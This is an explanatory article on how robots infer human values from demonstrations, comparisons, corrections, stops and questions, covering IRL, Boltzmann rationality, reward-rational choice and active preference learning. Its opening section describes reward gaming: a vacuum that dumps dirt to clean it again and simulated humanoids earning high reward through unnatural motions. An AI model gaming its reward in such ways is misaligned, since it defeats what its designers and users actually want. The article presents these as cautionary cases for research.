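# How Robots Learn Human Values by Working with People: The Main Algorithms and How They Relate

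## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Value alignment is the problem of making a robot act for what a person actually wants. Researchers use "robot" for any artificial agent that works on someone's behalf, such as a kitchen arm, a self-driving car or a program that books flights. One approach is for an engineer to write down the objective the robot should pursue. In another family of methods, developed since the late 1990s, the robot starts out unsure of the objective, treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it, and keeps learning as they work together. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell states the idea as three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

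### Why a written objective goes wrong

The standard cautionary example is a vacuum cleaner. In the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that if you score a cleaning agent by how much dirt it cleans up, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean that. The version people usually cite is in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of a later edition, where the score is the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift and the agent repeatedly cleans the floor and dumps the dirt back out. The agent isn't malfunctioning, because this behavior earns the highest score available.

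The textbook's fix is to reward clean floors, giving one point per clean square per time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. More generally, it advises designers to score the state of the world they want, not the behaviour they imagine will produce it. This is good advice, but it leaves two problems. Judging how clean a floor is takes more effort than weighing dirt, which is presumably why anyone would weigh the dirt in the first place. Two machines can also reach the same average cleanliness, one by doing mediocre work all day and the other by working in energetic bursts between long breaks, and rewarding clean squares doesn't settle which of them the household would prefer.

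One might reply that the vacuum is a toy and that any competent engineer would spot the problem. Recent evidence points the other way. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), looked at simulated humanoid robots whose test environment comes with ready-made rewards for walking and crawling. Of 67 learned behaviours, nine earned more than 75% on those rewards, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of the training process, the researchers then scripted two behaviours by hand, one hopping while facing backwards and one rocking in place, and these earned comparable reward. In a simulated care task, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well while at one point pressing on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. (There were only two raters, but it doesn't take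 a large panel to decide whether hopping backwards is walking.)

Designers mostly catch such mistakes by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that eight research teams described in correspondence how they chose their rewards, and all eight had used some version of the same procedure. They wrote a weighted sum, trained the car, looked at the result, adjusted the weights or features, and repeated. This finds the mistakes that show up in the trials. But Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a designer has particular training scenarios in mind, and a reward that works in all of them can still mislead a robot on terrain nobody thought of.

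### States, rewards and beliefs

The alternatives share a vocabulary, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) define in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A state is a description of the world at one moment, such as where the vacuum is and which squares are dirty. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. A reward function gives a number for each action in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and its value is the total reward an agent can expect from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards.

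We can represent a robot's uncertainty about what a person wants with a reward function R(s, a; θ), where s is the state, a is the action, and θ (theta) is an unknown reward parameter. θ determines which outcomes the person values and how much. For the household vacuum, θ could be a pair of weights, one on clean floors and one on quiet. The person knows θ, or at least acts as if they do, while the robot has only a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ.

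In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see part of the state. It acts on its belief about the state and revises that belief after every observation. Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate this with a robot lost in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot can recognise. The other three look identical, so it starts by giving each a probability of 1/3. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it doesn't see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth, so it has learned something about its position even though it didn't find the goal.

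If the hidden part of the state is θ and the observations are a person's actions, the same mathematics applies. The POMDP framework still makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, which matters a good deal for robots among people. Asking for directions takes time but improves the agent's belief, and the agent weighs the delay against the information as it would weigh the effects of any other action.

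### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal, or nearly so. Russell posed the problem under that name in 1998, though *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) notes a close forerunner in control theory from 1964. Andrew Ng and Russell presented algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

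Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for inferring a reward instead of copying what the person does, because the reward is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task. A robot that knows what someone's path across the kitchen was for can plan a new one when the table moves, whereas a robot that has only memorised the path cannot.

A robot that uses IRL to learn a person's reward function and then adopts it as its own may still fail to do what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with coffee. Someone's behaviour in the morning gives strong evidence that they want coffee, and IRL can pick that up. But if the robot adopts a reward for "I have coffee", "I" now refers to the robot, so it will brew a cup and keep it. The person needs a robot that wants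 *them* to have coffee. A simple fix is to define the robot's objective from the start as the person's reward, evaluated at the person's true θ, so that learning changes only the robot's belief about θ. If the person later gives up coffee, the robot stops making it, while its objective stays the same.

A harder problem is that ordinary IRL assumes that the robot only watches, and that the human acts as an expert in isolation, doing the task as efficiently as possible, as though no robot were there. Making coffee efficiently in front of a silent observer is a poor way to teach coffee-making. The observer never finds out where the spare beans are or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate, and it can't ask what the steam button does. People also behave differently when they know that somebody is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026, first presented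 in 2016) found that participants took different routes through a grid when showing a partner the goal than when merely reaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed both assumptions by recasting the problem as a game in which human and robot share one reward. The inference methods still come from plain IRL.

### From one action to a belief

People make mistakes, so a robot needs a rule connecting what a person values to what they will probably do. Nearly all the methods start from Boltzmann rationality:

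P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a now and act optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to them. The number β (beta) sets how reliable they are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best action. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is much of the formula's appeal. (Some papers divide by a "temperature" instead of multiplying by β. It is the same model.)

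After the robot sees the person act, it updates its belief using Bayes' rule. For each candidate θ, it multiplies the old probability by the chance that a person with that θ would have taken that action, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose a robot in a kitchen considers two goals equally likely, coffee and tea. The person can reach for the grinder or for the kettle. If they want coffee, the grinder is worth 2 and the kettle 1; if they want tea, the grinder is worth 1 and the kettle 2. (A wrong reach costs them a detour, not the drink.) They reach for the grinder. At β = 1, a coffee drinker does that with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73, and a tea drinker with probability e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.27. The new belief in coffee is

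(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

At β = 3 the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the belief in coffee rises to 0.95.

| β | Chance of the grinder if the goal is coffee | Belief in coffee after one reach | After two reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

The second and third columns match only because the example is symmetrical and the goals started out equally likely. If it were evening and the robot had started with a probability of 0.1 for coffee, the same reach would have raised it to 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.69 at β = 3.

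Each reach for the grinder multiplies the odds that the person wants coffee by e^β, so three reaches at β = 1 count as much as one reach at β = 3. Multiplying the odds this way assumes, as Ramachandran and Amir state, that the person's policy does not change over time or depend on what they did before. If someone reaches for the grinder three mornings in a row out of habit, the robot will count three choices, though the person has arguably made only one.

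The choice of β also affects what the robot does next. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when a robot has no further chance to learn, its best policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward function under its belief. Suppose the kitchen robot has the same two options as the person, plus a third worth 1.8 whichever drink the person wants. Depending on β, the same action by the person can leave the robot with a belief of 0.73 or 0.95 in coffee. At 0.73, the grinder has an expected worth of 1.73, so the robot takes the third option. At 0.95, the grinder's expected worth is 1.95, so the robot chooses the grinder.

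The robot normally gets β from its designer, which is a slight concern because a wrong value can make the robot overconfident. Bajgar and colleagues treat β as known and note that this is usual in the literature. If the designer sets β to 3 but the person's choices fit a value of 1, the robot is 95% sure when it should be 73% sure. Assuming a perfect human is worse. If such a robot sees the person reach once for the grinder and once for the kettle, it gives both goals probability zero, and Bayes' rule cannot normalize the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the equivalent setting in a simulated navigation task, where a simulated human chose demonstrations to be informative. The robot lost the least reward at an intermediate value. At the low end it learned nothing from watching, and at the high end too many values of θ predicted the same path.

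*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality, which it traces to work by Luce in 1959, models an inability to optimise the true reward but does not in itself model learning or exploration. If a person tries an unfamiliar roast to find out whether they like it, a robot that treats them as a noisy expert will mistake the experiment for a preference.

### Three questions to ask of any method

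Methods for learning what people want differ in many technical details, but three questions bring out most of what matters about them.

The earliest form of IRL assumes that the human acts optimally. The Bayesian version allows for errors, but only if they follow a Boltzmann model with a value of β that someone has supplied.

In plain IRL, the robot watches the human act and does nothing itself until afterwards. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, reserves the word "interactive" for settings where the human and the robot influence each other, so that what the robot does also affects what the human tells it next. A kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it meets a new tool is interactive in this sense, but a robot learning from a recording is not.

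A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would single it out, and behavioural data often would not. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions typically makes the same policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since that makes every policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial case, in which an agent keeps returning to one state, from which chance sometimes moves it to two others. The reward could plausibly be in any of the three, so they argue for keeping a belief over the possible reward functions rather than a single best guess. In the kitchen, enough mornings would distinguish a taste for coffee from a taste for tea, because the two predict different habits. But more mornings would never distinguish a taste for coffee from the same taste with one extra point for every option, because a constant added to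 every option cancels out of the Boltzmann formula.

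## Reading demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops by one rule

The person in the kitchen had two options, the grinder and the kettle, and the robot could see both. For most of what people do around robots, the options are less obvious. For example, someone might push a robot arm away from a laptop, hit the off switch, say "avoid the rug", or line up their shoes by the door before the robot arrives. Researchers first wrote a separate learning method for each kind of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a single rule covers many of these kinds of evidence.

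### Options and groundings

A trajectory ξ (xi) is a robot's behaviour from start to finish, and r(ξ; θ) is the trajectory's total reward for a person whose reward parameter is θ. To interpret feedback, the robot needs two things from its designer.

The choice set C contains the options the person had. It can be explicit, as when a screen shows two videos and the person picks the better one, or implicit, as when someone demonstrates a task they could have done in many other ways. The grounding ψ (psi) turns each option into robot behaviour. The robot needs a grounding because a reward function scores trajectories and can't directly score a sentence such as "avoid the rug".

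The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c); θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′); θ))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to whatever the options amount to after grounding. (If an option could mean several trajectories, the robot uses their average reward.) The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule as before.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for choosing this formula. Herbert Simon argued that people satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount ε. Of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β. In the kitchen, β = 1 describes someone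 who loses 0.27 per reach on average, and β = 3 someone who loses 0.05. This defence is weaker in practice because people's mistakes have patterns, and designers often know some of them as well as the average shortfall.

If the person never errs, their choice c* becomes an inequality:

r(ψ(c*); θ) ≥ r(ψ(c); θ) for every c in C

The robot throws out every θ that violates the constraint implied by the person's choice. This is much easier to compute than a full belief over θ, but a single mistaken choice can permanently eliminate the true θ.

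### Eight kinds of feedback

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding | Inequality if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Each trajectory stands for itself | The chosen one earns at least as much as the other |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Each trajectory stands for itself | The demonstration earns at least as much as any other trajectory |
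| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent by the push | This push leads to at least as much reward as any other push |
| Stop | Press "off" or do nothing | Off: the trajectory so far, then staying put. Nothing: the planned trajectory | Staying put earns at least as much as carrying on |
| Language | Every instruction the robot might hear | An even spread over the trajectories that fit the words | Trajectories that fit these words earn at least as much, on average, as those that fit any other instruction |
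| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environments | That behaviour earns at least as much true reward as any other candidate's |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person expected | After +1, the robot did at least as well as expected; after −1, no better |
| Initial state | Every state the robot might have found the world in | An even spread over the human histories that end in that state | Histories that end in the actual state earn at least as much, on average, as those that end in any other |

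Under the language row, a robot can also infer what an instruction implies but doesn't state. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said "Stay there". The robot can draw this conclusion without a special rule because "Stay there" is also in the choice set. The result matches the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners infer what speakers leave unsaid.

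A proxy reward is an objective written by hand. Under this rule, the robot treats it as evidence about the true reward and remains unsure about terrain that the training environments lacked. The robot also treats the initial state as evidence. If the carpet between the door and the far side of a room is pristine, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot can infer this without having watched them.

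Some types of feedback fit the scheme less closely than the table suggests. Jeon and colleagues had to modify the original methods for the initial state and for reward and punishment. Punishment is grounded in the trajectory the person expected, which the robot may never see. If the person expected exactly what the robot did, praise and punishment are grounded in the same trajectory, so neither carries any information. Ratings cause a similar problem. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the scheme to six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings, and grounds a rating in the trajectory the person rated, whatever number they gave. The Boltzmann formula alone would then make every number equally likely, so the method has to account for the number in some other way.

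The designer also has some freedom in defining the choice set. If a person edits the robot's planned trajectory, the designer can read the edit as the best one the person could have made, or only as better than the original plan. The second reading assumes less about the person, and the robot learns less from it.

### What each kind rules out

Jeon and colleagues compare the types in a small grid, where a robot has to get from a start square to a goal square with a rug in the way. The reward has three weights, for being on the rug, for getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. Initially, any of them could be positive or negative.

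Suppose the person compares two paths to the goal, one that goes around the rug and one that crosses three squares of it, and picks the first. The inequality is w_goal ≥ 3·w_rug + w_goal, which reduces to w_rug ≤ 0. This removes the half of the possible reward functions that give the rug a positive weight. But the goal's weight cancels out, so the robot still can't infer whether the person wants it to reach the goal.

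A demonstration of the same path around the rug rules out more, because the alternatives include every other path. Some never reach the goal, so the goal must be worth reaching. Others graze the rug and dirty it slightly, so dirt must be bad. The robot can infer the sign of all three weights, but not how bad a dirty square is compared with a clean one. A physical correction gives the robot the same information about the rug and the dirt, but none about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there. The instruction to avoid the rug and the initial state of the room each rule out about as much as the correction. After a proxy reward, many reward functions remain possible, because they would produce the same path in this grid.

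We can work out what a stop implies from its grounding. If the person stops the robot just before it reaches the rug, staying put gives a reward of 0, while carrying on would have given 3·w_rug + w_goal, so the stop implies that 3·w_rug + w_goal ≤ 0. One stop isn't enough to tell whether the penalty for crossing the rug outweighs the reward for reaching the goal, or whether the person doesn't want the robot at the goal at all, for reasons unrelated to the rug.

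Timing also matters, and the grounding can go badly wrong because it assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is for the rest of the episode. If the person hits the button when the robot is already on the rug, with ten steps left and two more rug squares to cross, the inequality becomes 10·w_rug ≥ 2·w_rug + w_goal, or 8·w_rug ≥ w_goal. For anyone who wants the robot to reach the goal, this can only be true if they *like* having it on the rug, which is clearly the wrong conclusion to draw from their stopping it there. A better grounding would account for the fact that people who stop a robot usually go over and move it.

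A person who can stop a robot can also do nothing, so the robot also gets evidence whenever nobody intervenes. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much evidence a robot gets when people don't correct it. They asked 60 people to supervise an arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm whenever they chose. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded 25% of the time for half of the participants and 75% of the time for the rest.

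The researchers expected people to trust the good arm too much and to over-correct the bad one. They found the reverse. People supervising the bad arm tended to withhold corrections that it needed (p < 0.0001), and people supervising the good arm were more prone to give corrections that it didn't need (p = 0.017). So silence was the poorest evidence of approval for the robot that most needed correcting. (The arm followed a script and never improved, although participants believed it was learning. They may have given up on the bad one.)

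### Learning from a push

Researchers have turned physical corrections into a working algorithm and tested it with people. Most robot arms, however, treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual method, an arm behaves like a spring, giving way when someone pushes it and returning to its planned path when they let go. If the arm is carrying a mug too high above the table, a person who wants it lower has to hold it down for the entire trip.

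Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argue in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the arm should change its objective as well as its position. They formulate the problem as a POMDP over θ, with pushes as the observations. Nobody can solve such a POMDP fast enough for a moving arm, so they simplify it. The arm keeps a single best estimate of θ, written θ̂, instead of a full belief. It compares whole trajectories instead of policies. It also plans as though it will know θ at the next moment, so it never moves to gather information and never relies on the person to push it into place.

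The reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) adds up each feature along the trajectory. The designer supplies the features, such as height above the table or the tilt of the cup. The arm then repeats the following steps:

1. It plans the trajectory ξ_R that earns the most under θ̂, and follows it with impedance control.
2. When the person pushes, it works out the trajectory they seem to want: ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H. Here U_H is the push, which is zero at every moment except the present, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the whole path bends smoothly while its two ends stay fixed.
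3. It updates its weights: θ̂_new = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).
4. It replans with the new weights.

The update in step 3 follows from the Boltzmann rule. Assume that the person prefers trajectories with a high reward but dislikes making large corrections, and that the robot starts with a bell-shaped prior around its first guess. If we also approximate the denominator, the update gives the most probable θ, and the step size α is the variance of the prior. The less certain the robot is at the start, the more each push changes its weights. The penalty for large corrections drops out because it doesn't depend on θ.

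Here is one update with numbers. An arm carrying a mug has a weight of 0 on height, so it doesn't care about height, and a weight of −0.5 on tilt. Its planned path has a height feature of 0.8 and a tilt feature of 0.1. The person pushes it down, and their hand also tips the mug a little, so the corrected path has a height of 0.5 and a tilt of 0.2. With α = 2:

- height: 0 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.6
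- tilt: −0.5 + 2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = −0.3

On these two features, the old path now scores −0.51 and the corrected one −0.36, so the arm now ranks the corrected path higher, as the person does. It will also keep the mug low over the next table, which it couldn't do if the correction had changed only its current path. But it has also wrongly learned to give less weight to avoiding spills, because the person's hand slipped.

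Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, using a seven-jointed robot arm. Each person worked with the arm both when it learned and when it only used impedance control, in varying order. The three tasks were keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Participants tried each task twice under each condition. The researchers showed them the path the arm was supposed to follow, so everyone was teaching a known objective.

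With the learning arm, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path was closer to the target (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, where higher was better, they rated the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 5.1 for effort, against 1.7 and 1.25 for the other arm. They didn't find it any more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". The gains are large, but the other arm couldn't learn at all, and the learning arm only had to find one unknown weight in each task. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) compared the shortcut with a slower method that keeps a full belief. In a simple simulation where the person behaved as the robot assumed, the shortcut's normalised regret (the reward it lost) was 0.62, against 0.55 for the slower method.

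A 2018 follow-up, which Losey and colleagues later reported at greater length, addressed the slipping hand. It assumes that each push is meant to change only one feature. The arm finds the feature that changed most, updates its weight and leaves the others alone. In the example above, height changed by 0.3 and tilt by 0.1, so the height weight would become −0.6 and the tilt weight would stay at −0.5, and the arm would avoid spilling as strongly as before. In simulation, this made no difference when the simulated person pushed perfectly. When the person tended to pull the arm towards their own body by accident, they had to correct it in 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when the arm updated all the weights at once.

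The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants taught an arm carrying a cup. In one task only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other both its height and tilt were wrong. When both were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, this method kept the tilt closer to the ideal but did worse on the height. Across both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo their own corrections. But they didn't push less or feel more successful. Participants also knew which version they were using, which could have affected how they pushed and what they reported.

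### Several kinds of feedback at once

In practice a robot might get demonstrations in the factory, corrections in the home and an occasional stop. If each piece of feedback is independent of the others once we know θ, the robot can simply multiply their likelihoods:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | θ) = P(c₁ | θ, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | θ, Cₙ)

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and β. In the rug example, suppose that β = 1, that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and that the robot assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that crossing the rug subtracts 2 from the reward or that it doesn't change it.

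| Feedback | Probability if the rug matters | Probability if it doesn't | Belief that the rug matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the path around the rug | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Stops the robot just before the rug | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

The stop is stronger evidence than the comparison that the rug matters. If the rug didn't matter, a person comparing the two paths would pick at random, but stopping the robot would sacrifice the goal with no benefit.

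Jeon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They start with 1,371 candidate settings for the weights on these goals. A proxy reward that works in two training environments eliminates many of them, but some of the rest produce bad motions in two new environments, such as moving too close to the person. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate produces the right motion in all four environments. Jeon and colleagues chose the feedback themselves, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

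Later systems use the same multiplication. *MAVRL* (2026) trains a neural network to approximate the combined inference. Since each type of feedback has its own likelihood, the designer doesn't have to weight each type by hand.

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines pushes with speech. A push on the steering wheel of a semi-autonomous car could be about the traffic cones, the puddle or the lane, and the person can clarify by saying "stay away from the cones." The method keeps the 2017 model of a push but handles language differently from Jeon and colleagues. A language model converts the sentence into a proposed change to each weight, along with a confidence, and the robot treats the proposal as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants. When the confidence is low, the push counts for more.

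Fifteen non-experts tried this in a driving simulator. The error in what the car learned was 0.58 with pushes alone, 0.57 when the update used only the language and 0.46 with both. People found the combination easier to understand than pushes alone but not significantly easier to use. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it.

The independence assumption is doubtful even for a series of pushes. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers robot arms that must move a bag past some cabinets without squashing the bag. A push on one arm may make sense only together with the next push on the other, so a robot that infers what the person wants from each push separately will misread both.

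The rule is also hard to compute, because its denominator sums over every option, which for demonstrations means every possible trajectory. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), robots that combine several sources of human feedback have needed either prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Neither is convenient while someone is holding the robot's arm. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) lists the usual workarounds, such as small state spaces, linear rewards and sampling, each of which has drawbacks.

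### Which kind the person chose

Multiplying likelihoods also leaves out the evidence in the person's earlier choice of whether to stop the robot, push it or talk to it. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice.

The stop before the rug is weaker evidence that the rug matters if the person could also have pushed the robot onto the path around it. That path would have been worth 1 whether or not the rug mattered. With all three options (stop, push, do nothing) in one choice set, the robot's belief that the rug matters rises to only 0.61 after the stop, instead of 0.73, because a person who wanted both a clean rug and a robot at the goal would probably have pushed.

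In the full version, the person first picks a type of feedback, with a probability that depends on how much reward they can expect it to bring about, and then picks an option within that type. Each stage has its own β, because a person might know when to push the robot's arm but find it too heavy to push well. Jeon and colleagues simulated this in a grid with lava, where the person could either correct the robot's path or turn it off. In one layout every available correction still went through lava, so turning the robot off was the sensible choice. A robot that took the choice of feedback type into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered the stop by itself. In another layout the person did better to correct the path, and not pressing "off" was evidence that they wanted the robot to reach the goal.

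This extra information exists only if people choose the type of feedback for reasons related to the task. When the simulated person picked the type at random and the robot assumed a deliberate choice, the robot's beliefs became very inaccurate and it lost a lot of reward. When the person was at least moderately deliberate, it mattered little if the robot misjudged the degree. In a real home, people may well press "off" instead of correcting the robot's arm because the button is closer. Jeon and colleagues recommend not assuming a deliberate choice for people who seem to be poor at choosing between types.

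### When the robot gets the options wrong

All of this depends on the choice set, which the robot has to guess for most kinds of feedback. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of someone buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If it knew the shopper had seen only one pack, it would learn nothing from the purchase, because the only option in a choice set has probability 1 whatever θ is.

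To measure the loss from assuming the wrong choice set, Freedman and colleagues simulated people giving demonstrations in four grids with lava. They drew the person's real choice set and the robot's assumed one at random, with 24 trials for each way the two sets could differ. The median loss was zero in every case, so the robot often behaved just as well despite its mistake. When both sets contained the best demonstration, a robot that left out some of the person's options tended to become overconfident, and one that added options tended to become underconfident. The average loss in these cases was close to zero, because the mistake helped about as often as it hurt.

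The serious failures came when the person couldn't give the best demonstration, the robot assumed they could, and the person had options missing from the robot's set of possible choices. Here the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. In one example, the person had only two bad paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set included this path and several better ones, but not the worse path that the person had rejected. The person's choice was therefore the worst path in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that they liked lava and long paths. If the set had included everything the person could do, the average loss would have been only 0.23.

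Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards choice sets that are too large. This guards against the worst case, but a robot whose set is too large can still draw the wrong conclusion, as the peanut robot did. In another of their experiments, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where a path must end, so they never considered a path that stopped short of it and avoided the lava altogether. The robot's set included that path, so the robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected it, and learned a badly wrong reward (a loss of 0.67).

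When the person does something outside the robot's choice set, the robot can at least detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default. The peanut robot can't detect its error this way, because both packs were on the shelf and the shopper bought one of them.

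## Robots that ask questions and show what they have learned

The peanut robot could have avoided its mistake by holding up both packs and asking which one the shopper preferred. When a robot shows someone two options and asks them to pick, it doesn't have to guess the choice set. But an answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information, so a robot that asks poor questions will have to ask many.

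### Choosing the next question

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had two reasons for letting the robot choose. People often can't demonstrate what they want, for instance when the robot has many joints or the task is an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and they can't easily put a number on it either. Also, the reward a robot learns depends strongly on the situations and trajectories it saw while learning. In their method, the robot does the following:

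1. It holds a belief over the reward weights θ.
2. It generates two trajectories that it could physically carry out.
3. It asks the person which is better.
4. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule, using the Boltzmann likelihood for comparisons.
5. It returns to step 2 with the new belief.

Step 2 is the hard part because a car or an arm has infinitely many possible trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues use optimisation to build each pair of trajectories from scratch. In simulated driving, their method found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't build new trajectories for those questions.

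To optimise a question, the robot needs a score for it, and Sadigh and colleagues use volume removal. When the robot applies Bayes' rule to an answer, the probabilities in its belief add up to less than one until it rescales them. The robot picks the question whose answer it expects to reduce this total the most. If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out every value of θ inconsistent with it, and the best question would cut the remaining possibilities in half, as in a game of twenty questions.

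But people make mistakes, and as a result volume removal can favor a question that teaches the robot nothing. Suppose the robot shows the same trajectory twice. The person can only pick at random, so the robot multiplies the probability of every θ by 1/2. This removes half the total, the most that a question with two answers can be expected to remove. But every θ loses the same proportion, so after rescaling, the robot's belief is what it was before. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score under volume removal. They argue that the method had worked in practice because the search for the best pair is difficult and tends to get stuck on pairs that score less well but teach the robot more.

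Almost identical pairs are a more common problem. If a robot's estimate of someone's preferred arm speed ranges from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal may lead the robot to ask whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could choose reliably.

### Expected information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with expected information gain, which takes into account how well the person can answer:

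information gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. It is 1 for an answer with even odds and 0 for a certain one. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second term is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the robot knew θ, which is the amount of noise in the person's answer. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

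Suppose an arm is carrying a mug, and the robot considers two rewards equally likely. Either the person mainly wants the mug kept low, or they mainly want it to arrive quickly. The robot could ask any of four questions:

| Option A or option B? | Chance of A if they want it low | Chance of A if they want it fast | Expected volume removed | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and slow, or high and fast | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
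| Slightly lower, or slightly faster | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.03 bits |
| The same path twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Low and fast, or high and slow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 bits |

In the top row, the robot expects A and B equally often, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Under either reward, a person would choose their preferred option 90% of the time, so the answer would still have an entropy of 0.47 bits even if the robot knew the reward. The robot therefore expects to gain 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the reward. In the next row, the split is 60/40, with an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the expected gain is only 0.03 bits. Volume removal gives both questions the same score because it depends only on the robot's overall prediction, which is 50/50 in both cases. It does rule out the question in the bottom row, which anyone could answer but which would give the robot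 no information.

The difference greatly affects how many questions the person has to answer. After one answer to the question in the top row, the robot is 90% sure which reward is right. With the 60/40 question, the person would have to give the same answer six times in a row before the robot was that sure, assuming each answer is independent.

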